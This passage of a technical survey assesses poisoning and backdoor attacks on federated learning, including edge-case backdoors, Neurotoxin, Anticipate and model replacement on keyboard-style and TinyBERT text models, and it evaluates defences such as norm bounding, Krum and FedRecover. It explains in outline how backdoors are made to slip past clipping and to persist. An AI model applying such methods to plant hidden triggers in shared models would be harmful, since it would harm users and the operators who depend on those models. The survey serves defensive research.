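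The limit must be stricter if the server gives more weight to clients with more data, as the original version of FedAvg does. Suppose 49 honest clients have 20 examples each and one attacker has 2,000, the supposedly realistic maximum. The attacker then gets 67% of the weight, compared with 2% if all clients count equally. Shejwalkar and colleagues say only that their server averages each parameter, but the small losses they report make more sense with equal weights. Google's keyboard system weights phones equally, but an operator who used the original formula would need a much lower limit than 100 times the average.

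### Poisoned customers in a consortium

For cross-silo training, the researchers tested only false data from customers or patients. They simulated 50 organisations, with each malicious user supplying 100 times the average amount of data. In one version they spread these users evenly among the organisations, and in another they concentrated them in a few.

Neither version had a noticeable effect, even with plain averaging and up to 10% of users malicious. The researchers explained that when the attackers are spread out, honest users outnumber them within each organisation, and when they are concentrated, honest organisations outnumber poisoned ones.

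This explanation is based on the number of attackers, but their influence on training also depends on how much data they supply. If 1% of users each supply 100 times as much data as the others, they supply just over half of all the data, and about half of each organisation's training set if they are spread evenly. Surprisingly, this did no harm. One possible reason is that the attackers made most of their examples by adding noise to a small number of originals, so the false data covered few kinds of input. Attackers with more varied data might do more harm.

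The concentrated version again depends on weighting. If all the users of one organisation in fifty are malicious and supply 100 times the usual data, that organisation has 2% of the weight when the server weights organisations equally and 67% when it weights them by data. A consortium could prevent this by agreeing on fixed weights or questioning a member whose dataset suddenly grew. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's statement that data poisoning has no impact on consortia. The experiment also doesn't cover a malicious employee who can change an organisation's update.

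### A theory of small samples

Shejwalkar and colleagues ended by asking for theoretical guarantees that apply when the server selects only a few of many clients. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) provides one for a broad class of robust aggregation rules. Most earlier proofs assumed that every client takes part in every round.

Random selection creates a problem that does not arise in those proofs. A robust rule tolerates only a certain number of attackers per round, always fewer than half, and a randomly selected group may contain more. If 20% of a large population is malicious and every client takes part, malicious clients can never form a majority. If the server instead selects 25 clients at random each round, they would form a majority about once in 2,700 rounds, so there is roughly a 31% chance of this happening at least once in 1,000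 rounds.

The extreme case is a server that selects one client per round. Any malicious client it selects controls the whole update, so if $M$% of clients are malicious, training stays safe for $T$ rounds with probability $(1 - M/100)^T$. Plain averaging that accepts updates of any size has the same weakness however many clients the server selects per round, because one attacker is enough to control the average. Selecting 50 clients for 500 rounds is then as dangerous as selecting one client for 25,000 rounds.

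For robust rules, Allouah and colleagues give a condition on the size of the round. Let $\beta = M/100$ be the malicious share of the population and $\alpha$ the share of a round that the rule can tolerate, with $\beta < \alpha < 1/2$. If the server selects at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\bigl(T/(1-p)\bigr)}{D(\alpha,\beta)},\qquad D(\alpha,\beta)=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta},$$

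then with probability at least $p$, no round out of $T$ contains more attackers than the rule tolerates. $D$ measures how far apart the two shares are. The further apart they are, the fewer clients the server needs.

To be 99% sure over 500 rounds with 20% of clients malicious, the server would need at least 53 clients per round. With 0.01% malicious, a round of 50 is enough if the rule tolerates three attackers, and a round of 5,000 is enough if it tolerates seven. An operator could use these numbers to decide how many values a trimmed mean should drop without knowing how many attackers are in each round, but would still need an upper limit on $M$.

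Tolerating attackers has a cost. In Allouah and colleagues' bound, part of the error remains however long training lasts, and it is proportional to

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2\right).$$

Here $K$ is the number of training steps each client takes before sending its update, $\sigma^2$ measures the random noise in those steps, and $\zeta^2$ measures how much clients' data differ. If the steps are small enough, taking more of them averages out the noise, but it doesn't reduce the part of the bound due to differences in clients' data. Including more clients in each round reduces $\alpha$. In the example, $\alpha$ falls from 6% (three in 50) to 0.14% (seven in 5,000), which makes this part of the bound about 43 times smaller. Beyond a certain size, adding more clients helps less and less.

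Larger rounds therefore help robust rules but hurt an undefended average. They make the proportion of attackers more predictable, so a server using a robust rule can plan for fewer of them. But if the server takes a plain average and accepts updates of any length, a single attacker can ruin the model, and each additional client makes selecting one more likely.

The newer attacks that rely on fake clients assume a much larger share of attackers. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* assumes a proportion at which a round of 25 clients would include an attacker 99% of the time, compared with 0.25% at $M = 0.01$. These attacks are a concern for systems that can't keep fake clients out, but they don't contradict the 2022 results for populations with very few attackers.

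## Do backdoor attacks still work under realistic conditions?

Backdoors have survived realistic tests better than untargeted attacks. A backdoor only has to change the model's answer on a few inputs, and if those inputs are rare, honest clients seldom send updates that would correct it. Backdoors still worked in several simulations with norm bounding and attackers who took part in only some rounds. However, those simulations gave the attacker at least five times the share of updates that Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits allow, and many of the backdoors faded once the attacker stopped taking part.

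### Sevens read as ones

Sun and colleagues tested model replacement on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' 7s as 1s. In the two earlier backdoor papers, usually only the attacker held examples of the target. Sun and colleagues gave honest clients correctly labeled examples too, so ordinary training worked against the backdoor.

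In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. When the server limited updates to a length of 3, the attack failed even with an attacker in every round, and the model read other digits about as well as before. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop the attack, but combining it with a little random noise helped considerably. Even without a defence, the attack worked less well when the attacker controlled fewer than 1% of clients. It also worked less well when the attacker targeted more writers, because the model had to learn more wrong answers and more honest clients could correct it.

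The noise Sun and colleagues used was weak by the standards of a deployed system. One update of length 5, averaged across 30 clients, can move the model by at most 0.17. If they added the noise to the average, its standard deviation was between 0.15 and 0.95 times that amount. The range is wide because 0.025 is described as the variance in the text but as the standard deviation in a figure label. In Google's British English keyboard model, the equivalent ratio was at least about seven.

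### Inputs that nobody else has

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) proposed that the attacker choose "edge cases", which are inputs that honest clients rarely or never have. Formally, every target input $x$ must have a probability above zero and at most some small $p$ under the distribution of the clients' data. The probability must be above zero because inputs that could never occur are easier to detect.

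They tried five tasks:

| Data | Rare input | Wrong answer | Clients | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck | 200 | 10 |
| Handwritten digits | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 | 3,383 | 30 |
| ImageNet photographs | People in certain ethnic dress | An unrelated label | 1,000 | 10 |
| Tweets | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative | 1,948 | 10 |
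| Reddit posts | Sentences about Athens | A word that makes the sentence negative | 80,000 | 100 |

The digit task closely repeats the earlier experiment, with the same number of writers and the same confusion of 7 with 1. The main difference is that the 7s now come from Swedish priests of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and no honest client has samples of their handwriting.

In the simplest version of the attack, data poisoning, the attacker mixes mislabelled edge cases with ordinary examples and lets the client's normal software train on them. This attack was weak when the data contained too few edge cases or only edge cases. In a stronger version, the attacker controls the training code and repeatedly pulls the model back to within a fixed distance of the shared model, so that the update stays under the server's size limit. The strongest version also scales the update up as far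 as the limit allows.

Wang and colleagues tested these attacks against defences, with one attacker taking part every ten rounds, which corresponds to $M = 1$ with ten clients per round. Both versions in which the attacker controlled the training code got past every defence tested, including norm bounding with limits of 1.5 and 2. Data poisoning got past norm bounding but usually failed against Krum and Multi-Krum. On the photographs, enough noise stopped the backdoor but also lowered ordinary accuracy, and recognition of correctly labelled Southwest planes suffered most.

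The data poisoning result matters most for a keyboard app. A content farm with genuine phones can't skip clipping, but in this simulation it could still insert the backdoor gradually, through many updates of permitted length.

### Why the two studies disagree

Sun and colleagues targeted inputs from writers whose phones might correct the model in any round, while Wang and colleagues targeted edge cases that honest clients usually didn't have. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half of the edge cases, correctly labelled, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong. It weakened further when honest clients held 90%. So norm bounding contains a backdoor much better when honest clients regularly train on the inputs it affects.

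However, a backdoor that responds to a rarely typed phrase affects very few people. Wang and colleagues accept this and worry mainly about harm to small groups, such as people whose dress or handwriting is unusual in the training data. An attacker who wants to promote a restaurant to millions of people needs a common phrase, and honest clients will supply many examples of it.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) independently tests the defences. On CIFAR-10, norm bounding cut backdoor accuracy from 90% to 26%, and a tighter limit with weak noise cut it to 16%. On Reddit posts, three backdoors stayed 60 to 70% accurate under norm bounding, and noise lowered this only slightly. The Reddit result is more worrying because the task was next-word prediction, the main use of federated learning on phones.

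Wang and colleagues also claim that backdoors are unavoidable in principle. They start from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. Suppose that altering each of $m$ target inputs by at most $\varepsilon$ would fool the model. Then they prove that changing the weights $\mathbf{W}_l$ of a single layer can produce the same errors on the unaltered inputs, with a change no larger than

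$$\lVert \mathbf{W}_l-\mathbf{W}_l'\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho_l},$$

where $\rho_l$ measures how distinct the examples look to that layer. The change leaves the model's behaviour on the ordinary examples intact. If the bound is small, a limit on the length of updates can't rule the backdoor out.

The proof needs a layer with at least as many units as there are ordinary and target examples combined. A small keyboard model that learns from millions of phones has far fewer. The theorem also shows only that a backdoored model exists close to the honest one. The attacker must still move the server's model to that point, even though the server clips updates and selects the attacker only occasionally, and honest clients pull the model back. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues found smaller models harder to backdoor, which is an advantage for phones, although smaller models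 also did worse at their ordinary task.

### How long a backdoor lasts

Once an attacker stops taking part, later updates from honest clients tend to erase the backdoor. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains this using the example of a single parameter that the attacker raises to create the backdoor. If honest clients also use that parameter, any later round may push it back down, so the backdoor's chance of surviving shrinks with every round.

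The Neurotoxin attack inserts a backdoor while avoiding the parameters that honest clients change most. The attacker takes the combined update from the previous round, finds the small percentage of parameters with the largest changes, and does not change them. This works because a few parameters usually account for most of an update's length.

They measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker's last appearance for which the backdoor still works more than half the time. On Reddit posts, with norm bounding in every test, they compared Neurotoxin with the ordinary attack:

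| Test on Reddit posts | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| Two-word trigger | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 32 | 122 |
| Weak noise added by the server | 13 | 41 |
| 100 devices per round instead of 10 | 56 | 154 |

Neurotoxin extended the backdoor's lifespan most when the trigger was a single word. The word was common, so honest clients' updates quickly erased the ordinary backdoor. This partly answers the objection that only rare phrases make good targets. Noise hurt Neurotoxin more than the ordinary attack, cutting its backdoor's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41, because noise disturbs the parameters that honest clients barely change just as much as it disturbs the rest.

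Zhang and colleagues say their attacker controls less than 1% of the system. In the weakest attack they tested, 40 of about 22,000 updates were malicious, or 0.18%. In a larger test, with 100 devices per round, 150 of 300,000 were malicious, or 0.05%, which is only five times the 0.01% limit for model poisoning. But these percentages are averages over all of training. In the rounds where the attacker was present, it supplied one update in ten, or one in a hundred in the larger test. In one of Google's keyboard rounds, a single phone supplies one update in 6,500.

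Durability matters more when the server selects fewer clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server selects 50 per round, an attacker appears about once every 200 rounds, and even a backdoor with Neurotoxin's longest lifespan in the table would expire before the next attacker appeared. With 6,500 per round, an attacker appears in about half of all rounds and can keep renewing the backdoor, but each clipped update has so little weight that it is hard to make the backdoor strong enough.

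### Planning for other people's updates

With Neurotoxin, a client also needs two successive versions of the model to see what changed in the previous round, and a rarely selected phone may not have both. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker whom the server selects at random, with long gaps between selections.

Their attack, called Anticipate, simulates the next few rounds before sending anything. The attacker uses its own data to imitate other clients, combines their imagined updates with its own, and repeats this for up to $k$ rounds. It then adjusts the malicious update $\theta_{\text{mal}}$ to minimise

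$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_i)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_i)\Bigr],$$

where $\theta_i$ is the predicted shared model after $i$ rounds, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ its error on the backdoor and $\mathcal{L}$ its error on ordinary data. An ordinary backdoor attack considers only the model it is about to send. Anticipate looks for an update that will still work after other people have trained on top of it.

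The researchers trained for 2,000 rounds with ten clients in each. The attacker took part in 50 or 100 random rounds among the first 500, and the server used norm bounding. The table gives the average accuracy of the backdoor after the attacker's last appearance, over five runs:

| Data | Ordinary attack | Anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, divided unevenly | 48% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10, divided evenly | 59% | 81% |
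| Reddit posts | 11% | 31% |
| Tweets | 27% | 30% |

The paper's opening example, in which the backdoor ends at 60% instead of 20%, uses photographs. On Reddit posts, the task most similar to a phone keyboard's, the improved backdoor failed more than two-thirds of the time. On tweets, the improvement was slight.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, 2% of the updates in the first 500 rounds were malicious, the share expected if an attacker controls two of the 100 clients and clients are selected at random. The attack took hold more slowly when rounds had more than 20 clients. But Wen and colleagues kept the number of malicious updates at 100 in that test, so going from 5 to 30 clients per round also cut the attacker's share of updates from 4% to 0.7%. The test doesn't show whether large rounds are safer when the attacker's share stays the same.

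Krum, Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median all stopped the attack, but they noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy. Wen and colleagues designed the attack to defeat norm bounding, which they considered the main defence in industry, and did not try to adapt it to the other three defences.

### Six attacks on photographs, text and tables

Chen and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison in March 2026 and concluded that idealised simulations "often" overstate the danger of backdoor attacks. Their experiments support a more limited claim, that some attacks become weaker or less reliable when clients differ.

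They tested six attacks, including model replacement, Neurotoxin and Wang and colleagues' edge-case attack. The other three were DBA, which divides a trigger pattern into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece to train on; CerP, in which malicious clients coordinate so that each update looks harmless on its own; and A3FL, which keeps adapting its trigger during training. They ran all six on the image datasets, and all but CerP and A3FL on text and tables.

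| Type | Datasets | Model | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10, FEMNIST (handwriting) | ResNet18 | 2,000 |
| Text | AGNews (news topics), IMDB (film reviews) | TinyBERT | 500 |
| Tables | Purchase100 (shopping), Texas100 (hospital records) | Small fully connected network | 500 |

There were 100 clients, ten per round, and the attacker controlled 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 of them. The server used FedAvg without any defence against poisoning. In the "ideal" condition, all clients had similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections. In the "practical" condition, clients had different mixtures of classes, slower clients trained less, and some updates never arrived. FEMNIST kept its original division by writer in both conditions.

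Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets under ideal conditions, and several still did well on CIFAR-10, AGNews and IMDB under practical conditions. On Texas100, only the edge-case attack stayed consistently effective. On Purchase100, model replacement mostly failed. DBA succeeded there at one of the tested percentages of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed at that percentage, so an operator would have noticed. Adding malicious clients did not reliably make the attacks stronger.

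Other differences between the tabular and text experiments could explain part of this result, so it doesn't establish that tabular data is safer. Both tabular tasks have 100 classes, while IMDB has two and AGNews four. A trigger that only makes the model guess at random would produce the attacker's answer about half the time with two classes, but about 1% of the time with 100. The text models had also learned from other text before federated training began.

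The failure of model replacement is also hard to interpret. The attack works by scaling up the malicious update, but Chen and colleagues say that practical attackers should never do this and that their own threat model excludes it. Yet their description of the attack includes scaling, and they don't report the factor. If they left scaling out, they tested the attack without the step that makes it work.

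They also leave out the triggers, the target labels and the share of poisoned examples on each malicious client, and promise them in a later release. Such details can change results considerably. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, reports that A3FL's official code lets poisoned images take values that real images can't have, and that fixing this made the attack much weaker. It also reports that Neurotoxin's code trains and tests the backdoor on the same examples. Chen and colleagues reimplemented both attacks but don't discuss either problem.

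The study is an unreviewed preprint. It describes untargeted attacks but omits their results because they are incomplete, so its general statements about poisoning are based on the backdoor experiments.

### A final score of 95%

Most backdoor studies report how often the backdoor works after the last round of training. Chen and colleagues instead use the last 10% of rounds. If $a_t$ is the success rate after round $t$, and $R$ is the set of those final rounds, they compute the mean and the spread:

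$$\mu=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}a_t,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t\in R}(a_t-\mu)^2}.$$

They call the second measure a variance, but their formula is for a standard deviation, so it is in percentage points like the mean. They compute the same two figures for the model's ordinary accuracy, to see whether an attack would be noticed.

In a run of 500 rounds, the measures cover about 50 rounds. Suppose the backdoor's success rate alternates between 15% and 95% from one round to the next. The attack would score 95% if training ended on a high round and 15% if it ended one round earlier, although its mean is 55%.

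| Success over the last 50 rounds | Final round | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| Alternates between 15% and 95% | 95% | 55% | 40 |
| Rises evenly from 15% to 95% | 95% | 55% | 24 |
| Falls evenly from 95% to 15% | 15% | 55% | 24 |

If the company were equally likely to release the model from any of those rounds, the mean would be the backdoor's expected success rate in the released version. This estimates risk better than the standard in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, which required only one successful round.

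The last two rows have the same mean and spread, but one backdoor is taking hold and the other is disappearing. Neither measure reflects the order of the rounds, so researchers should also plot success over time. They should repeat the whole run too, because the spread within one run doesn't show how much results vary between runs. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) found that one attack's success varied greatly between passes through the data and between random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulation's random choices. That work concerns organisations that hold different facts about the same people, but the same precaution applies here.

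### Two calculations about selection

Chen and colleagues give two examples to show that earlier studies let attackers take part too often. In the first, the attack needs several malicious clients in the same round. If ten of 100 clients are selected, they say, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients in a round.

The exact answer is 69. The figure of 71 follows from treating the ten selections as independent, as if the server could pick the same client twice. A server picks ten different clients, so the number of malicious ones, $X$, follows the hypergeometric distribution. If the attacker controls $m$ clients,

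$$P(X\ge 4)=\sum_{j=4}^{10}\frac{\binom{m}{j}\binom{100-m}{10-j}}{\binom{100}{10}}.$$

This gives 98.9% for $m=68$ and 99.1% for $m=69$. The correction is small and doesn't affect the argument. With ten malicious clients, the largest number tested, four or more would appear together in only 0.8% of rounds.

The second example is more misleading. From the 0.001% chance that the server picks a given client five rounds in a row, they conclude that an attack of that length is almost impossible. But that figure applies to one particular client. An attacker with several clients only needs the server to select any one of them each time. With ten of the 100 clients, the chance of having at least one in a round is

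$$1-\frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}}\approx 0.67,$$

and the chance of having one in each of five given rounds is $0.67^5$, or about 13%. Over 500 rounds, such a run is almost certain to occur at some point.

The same is true to a lesser degree in a large population. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and each round selects 6,500 clients, the chance that five given consecutive rounds all include a malicious client is about 2.5%. It would usually be a different phone each time, but the attacker can coordinate them. The small weight of each update limits the attack, and Chen and colleagues' calculation leaves this out.

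### Rare selection or different clients?

Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker attacks partly to random selection and partly to differences among clients, but their experiment may not separate the two. They define the ideal and practical conditions only by how much clients differ, and say that malicious clients were selected at random like the others. If this was true in both conditions, selection can't explain any of the difference in results. If the ideal condition instead used a fixed schedule, both selection and client differences changed, so the experiment doesn't show which one weakened the attacks.

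Several attacks came close to perfect success under ideal conditions. If clients were also selected at random in those experiments, random selection alone does little to stop an attacker who controls 1 to 10% of clients when the server has no defence.

Other studies tested the effect of selection more directly. Sun and colleagues found that attackers who appeared on a fixed schedule were only slightly more effective than attackers whom the server selected at random, when both appeared equally often on average. Wen and colleagues compared attacks in consecutive rounds with attacks in random rounds, using unevenly divided photographs. In random rounds, average accuracy after the last attack was lower for the ordinary attack (48%, compared with 64% in consecutive rounds) but higher for Anticipate (74%, compared with 68%). The comparison is rough because their paper gives two different figures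 for the number of consecutive rounds. Still, how often the attacker appears seems to matter more than whether it appears at regular intervals.

The lowest value of $M$ that Chen and colleagues tested, 1%, is 100 times the proposed limit for model poisoning and ten times the limit for data poisoning. They couldn't have tested a lower percentage with only 100 clients. They tightened some assumptions but kept the small population that Shejwalkar and colleagues had criticised. They also left out norm bounding, which Google's keyboard models use. Their results are therefore closer to what might happen in a small, undefended network than in Gboard.

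### Whether differences among clients help the attacker

Simulations usually make clients' data differ by dividing each class among them at random, in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A parameter, $\alpha$, controls how uneven the division is. A very large $\alpha$ gives every client nearly the same mix of classes, while a small $\alpha$ leaves many clients with only a few classes.

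Chen and colleagues' practical condition uses $\alpha = 0.9$, which is not especially uneven, since *Bypassing Krum* (2026) calls 0.7 mild and 0.3 strong. Dao and colleagues list *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* and the A3FL paper among the studies that had already used 0.9, so the practical condition has the same $\alpha$ as some of the research it is meant to correct. Its new elements are the slower clients and the lost updates.

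Results for other attacks are mixed. Anticipate became less effective as the researchers lowered $\alpha$, down to 0.25, probably because the attacker uses its own data to imitate other clients, and that data represents them less well when clients' data differs. The attack in *Bypassing Krum* succeeded 99.9% of the time at $\alpha=0.7$ and 98.2% at 0.3 against a server that uses Krum. *SPA* (2025) also reports consistent results for its attack, for $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1,000.

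Differences between clients' data can therefore weaken an attack that depends on predicting other clients, but they may have little effect on attacks that don't. They can also help an attacker hide, as Baruch and colleagues suggested for untargeted attacks. No single adjustment for heterogeneity would convert the success rate from a simulation with uniform data into one for a real population.

A client running a slow attack may also miss the server's deadline. Anticipate is much slower than an ordinary attack because it simulates several rounds of training for every update. But Wen and colleagues point out that the server has to wait for slow phones anyway, and that an attacker can use hardware several times faster than the slowest phone the server allows.

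## Do findings about defences transfer?

Many published defences would fail in deployed systems because the server couldn't run them. Others would exclude too many honest clients, or have been tested only against weak attacks in small simulations. Norm bounding avoids most of these problems in very large client populations, but it protects only weakly against backdoors, and a small consortium may have good reason to use a stronger defence.

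### Defences the server can't run

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) sorts published defences by when they act and what the server must know. Most act on the server before it combines clients' updates, but secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. The paper gives Cronus and Auror as examples of defences that work without access to clients' updates. Auror is a doubtful example, because *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as grouping clients by the values in their updates.

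Some defences also need a history of each client, such as FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model using stored past updates from every client. *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) explains why this doesn't suit phones. If a server selects 10 of 1,000 clients per round for 1,000 rounds, it receives about ten updates from each client, roughly 100 rounds apart, which is too few to predict the next one. The average phone that trained Google's American English keyboard took part 1.4 times, and phones take part anonymously, so the server couldn't assemble a history anyway. FoolsGold has the same problem because it compares clients' accumulated updates to find those that are suspiciously alike.

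FLTrust requires the server to have a small, clean dataset of its own. The server trains on this data and weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's update. Updates that point the opposite way get no weight. A group of hospitals might be able to assemble such a dataset. A keyboard company doesn't have its users' text, so it would have to get clean data elsewhere, and that data might not resemble its users' messages.

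### Checking updates that stay hidden

Norm bounding has a version of the same problem, because the server can't see individual updates and has to trust each client to clip its own. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for that trust. Each client sends a commitment, which is a scrambled version of its update that it can't change afterwards, and a zero-knowledge proof. The server uses the proof to check that the hidden update is within the limit, and still sees only the total of all the updates.

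Proving that an update is within the size limit takes extra computing time and bandwidth, because the client has to commit to every parameter. A parameter normally takes 4 bytes, while a commitment to it on a standard elliptic curve takes at least 32. Without counting the proof, an update with ten million parameters would therefore grow from 40 megabytes to at least 320, which is a lot for a phone to upload over home wi-fi. The proof also covers only the size of the update, so a backdoor that fits within the limit passes the check.

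Other designs try to run more complex defences on hidden updates. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a scheme that measures the similarity of encrypted updates and reportedly withstands attacks from up to half of the clients. According to the review, such encryption uses extra memory, adds delay and has to approximate some of the operations in a neural network. Protected hardware is faster, but it has limited memory and requires trust in the manufacturer.

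A cheaper compromise would be to add up the updates in small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages. The server would see those averages but no single update. Bucketing, a method for clients with different data, already averages updates in groups before applying a rule such as Krum. However, one malicious client can spoil a whole group. With groups of size $s$, Krum's condition becomes

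$$2f+2<\frac{n}{s}.$$

Splitting 50 clients into groups of five gives ten averages, so the rule tolerates 3 attackers instead of 23. This lower tolerance matters much less when attackers are rare. If Google's 6,500 phones were in groups of 100, the rule would tolerate 31 attackers, and if 0.01% of phones were malicious, a round would contain fewer than one attacker on average. Users would lose some privacy, because a sum over 100 people hides each person less well than a sum over 6,500.

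### What it costs to compare every pair

Krum and Multi-Krum compute the distance between every two updates. With $n$ updates there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 100 times as many clients means about 10,000 times as many comparisons. For a model with a million parameters, each distance takes about three million operations, since the server has to subtract, square and add for every parameter. The table assumes a computer that performs 100 billion operations per second:

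| | 50 updates | 5,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,225 | 12,497,500 |
| Operations to compare all pairs | 3.7 billion | 37 trillion |
| Time to compare all pairs | 0.04 seconds | About 6 minutes |
| Operations to measure each update's length | 0.1 billion | 10 billion |
| Time to measure each update's length | 0.001 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

At six minutes per round, 3,000 rounds would take 13 days. The server would also need to keep all 5,000 updates in memory, about 20 gigabytes, whereas averaging needs only a running total. A large company could manage this, and graphics processors would cut the time greatly. Computing time and memory alone therefore don't rule out Multi-Krum for phones, although they make norm bounding more attractive.

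Some defences are far slower. Zhang and colleagues timed defences on a small digit-recognition model. Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. DnC, which finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards those furthest along it, took 735 times as long, and FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long. The slowest, DeepSight, reportedly took 1.71 million times as long, partly because it tests the model on up to 20,000 random inputs. Averaging is very quick, so a defence that takes 50 times as long may hardly lengthen a training round, but one that takes a million times as long would lengthen it noticeably.

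### Honest clients in the minority

Suppose ten honest clients train a keyboard model, and one parameter controls whether it suggests "color" or "colour". Seven Americans send −1 and three Britons send +1. The plain average is −0.4, so the British spelling has some influence. The median is −1. A trimmed mean that allows for three attackers drops three values from each end, including all the British ones, and also gives −1. Norm bounding with a limit of 1 leaves the average at −0.4, because no update exceeds the limit.

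The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues suggests that some defences can reduce accuracy when clients hold different kinds of data. In one set of tests on handwritten digits, attackers tried to cause particular errors, and each client took one training step per round. With similar data on every client, Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and Bulyan all kept ordinary accuracy between 94% and 97%. With uneven data, their accuracy fell to between 75% and 82%, while plain averaging stayed at 94.7% and norm bounding at 95%. Since the attacks barely hurt plain averaging's accuracy, most of the loss probably came from the defences discarding honest updates. But when clients took several steps per round, Multi-Krum and the median were more accurate than plain averaging even with uneven data.

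Defences that try to identify attackers face a further difficulty when attackers are rare. Khan and colleagues simulated 300 clients, 60 of them malicious, with a detector that made mistakes. If it misses 10% of attackers and wrongly flags 10% of honest clients, it catches 54 attackers and excludes 24 honest clients. The same detector would perform very differently on a million phones of which 0.01% are malicious:

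| | 300 clients, 20% malicious | One million clients, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers caught | 54 | 90 |
| Attackers missed | 6 | 10 |
| Honest clients excluded | 24 | 99,990 |
| Honest clients excluded per attacker caught | 0.4 | 1,111 |

A detector that looks useful in the simulation would shut out a tenth of the users to remove 90 phones.

Overall accuracy may not reveal the harm of wrongly excluding honest clients. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Khan and colleagues found that wrongly excluding up to 30% of honest clients made little difference to the recovered model. If those clients were chosen at random, this is unsurprising, because others with similar data remained. A real detector would mostly exclude people with unusual data, such as speakers of a minority dialect, leaving nobody to represent them. The model would get worse for those people while its average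 accuracy hardly changed.

Raj P V and colleagues say that distinguishing poisoning from ordinary differences between clients is still an unsolved problem. They suggest methods for identifying the cause of an unusual update, but a server that can't see a client's data has little evidence of that cause.

### Fifty papers and an easy dataset

In 2023 Khan and colleagues reviewed how 50 papers on defences had tested their claims:

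| Choice | How common it was | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A slow training algorithm | About 40% | Makes attacks look more harmful |
| Conclusions based mainly on MNIST | About 30% | Makes the defence look better |
| The same mix of data on every client | Nearly 50% | Makes the defence look better |
| Only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | Almost 40% | Makes the defence look better |

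MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits, and it's so easy that a model can learn it well even under attack. Khan and colleagues showed this by attacking a trimmed mean with the method of Fang and colleagues, using 20% malicious clients:

| Data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| FEMNIST | 82% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 50% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the loss on MNIST is less than one point. The trimmed mean would look like a success to someone who tested only on MNIST but a failure to someone who tested on CIFAR-10.

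FedSGD is a slow algorithm in which each client takes one training step per round instead of many. The paper that introduced FedRecover used it to train on MNIST for 2,000 rounds and reported that the attack cut accuracy with a trimmed mean from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used a well-tuned version of FedAvg, which needed only 50 rounds and lost two percentage points of accuracy. They reason that faster training leaves the attacker less time. Using FedSGD can therefore make a new defence look necessary, and testing that defence on MNIST can make it look effective.

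The way a simulation divides data among clients also affects how robust a defence looks. The method of Fang and colleagues sorts clients into as many groups as there are classes, and gives everyone in a group the same mix of classes. Each honest client then has data similar to that of many others, which makes robust aggregation easier. The Dirichlet method gives every client a different mix. Khan and colleagues found that the trimmed mean looked more robust with Fang and colleagues' method, and they recommend the Dirichlet method.

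They also say that over 95% of the papers left out the strongest attacks. This is too harsh on some of them. The papers that proposed Krum and the trimmed mean appeared years before one of those attacks, the 2021 method by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who also co-wrote the review.

FedRecover was their detailed case study. They couldn't obtain its code, so they reimplemented it and checked that their version matched the published results on the easy datasets. On MNIST it brought a poisoned model back to 91% accuracy, close to the 92% that honest clients could achieve alone. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 it fell short by 11 and 19 points. It did well on FEMNIST when the server requested fresh updates from clients every third round, but retraining from scratch for the same number of fresh rounds worked just as well.

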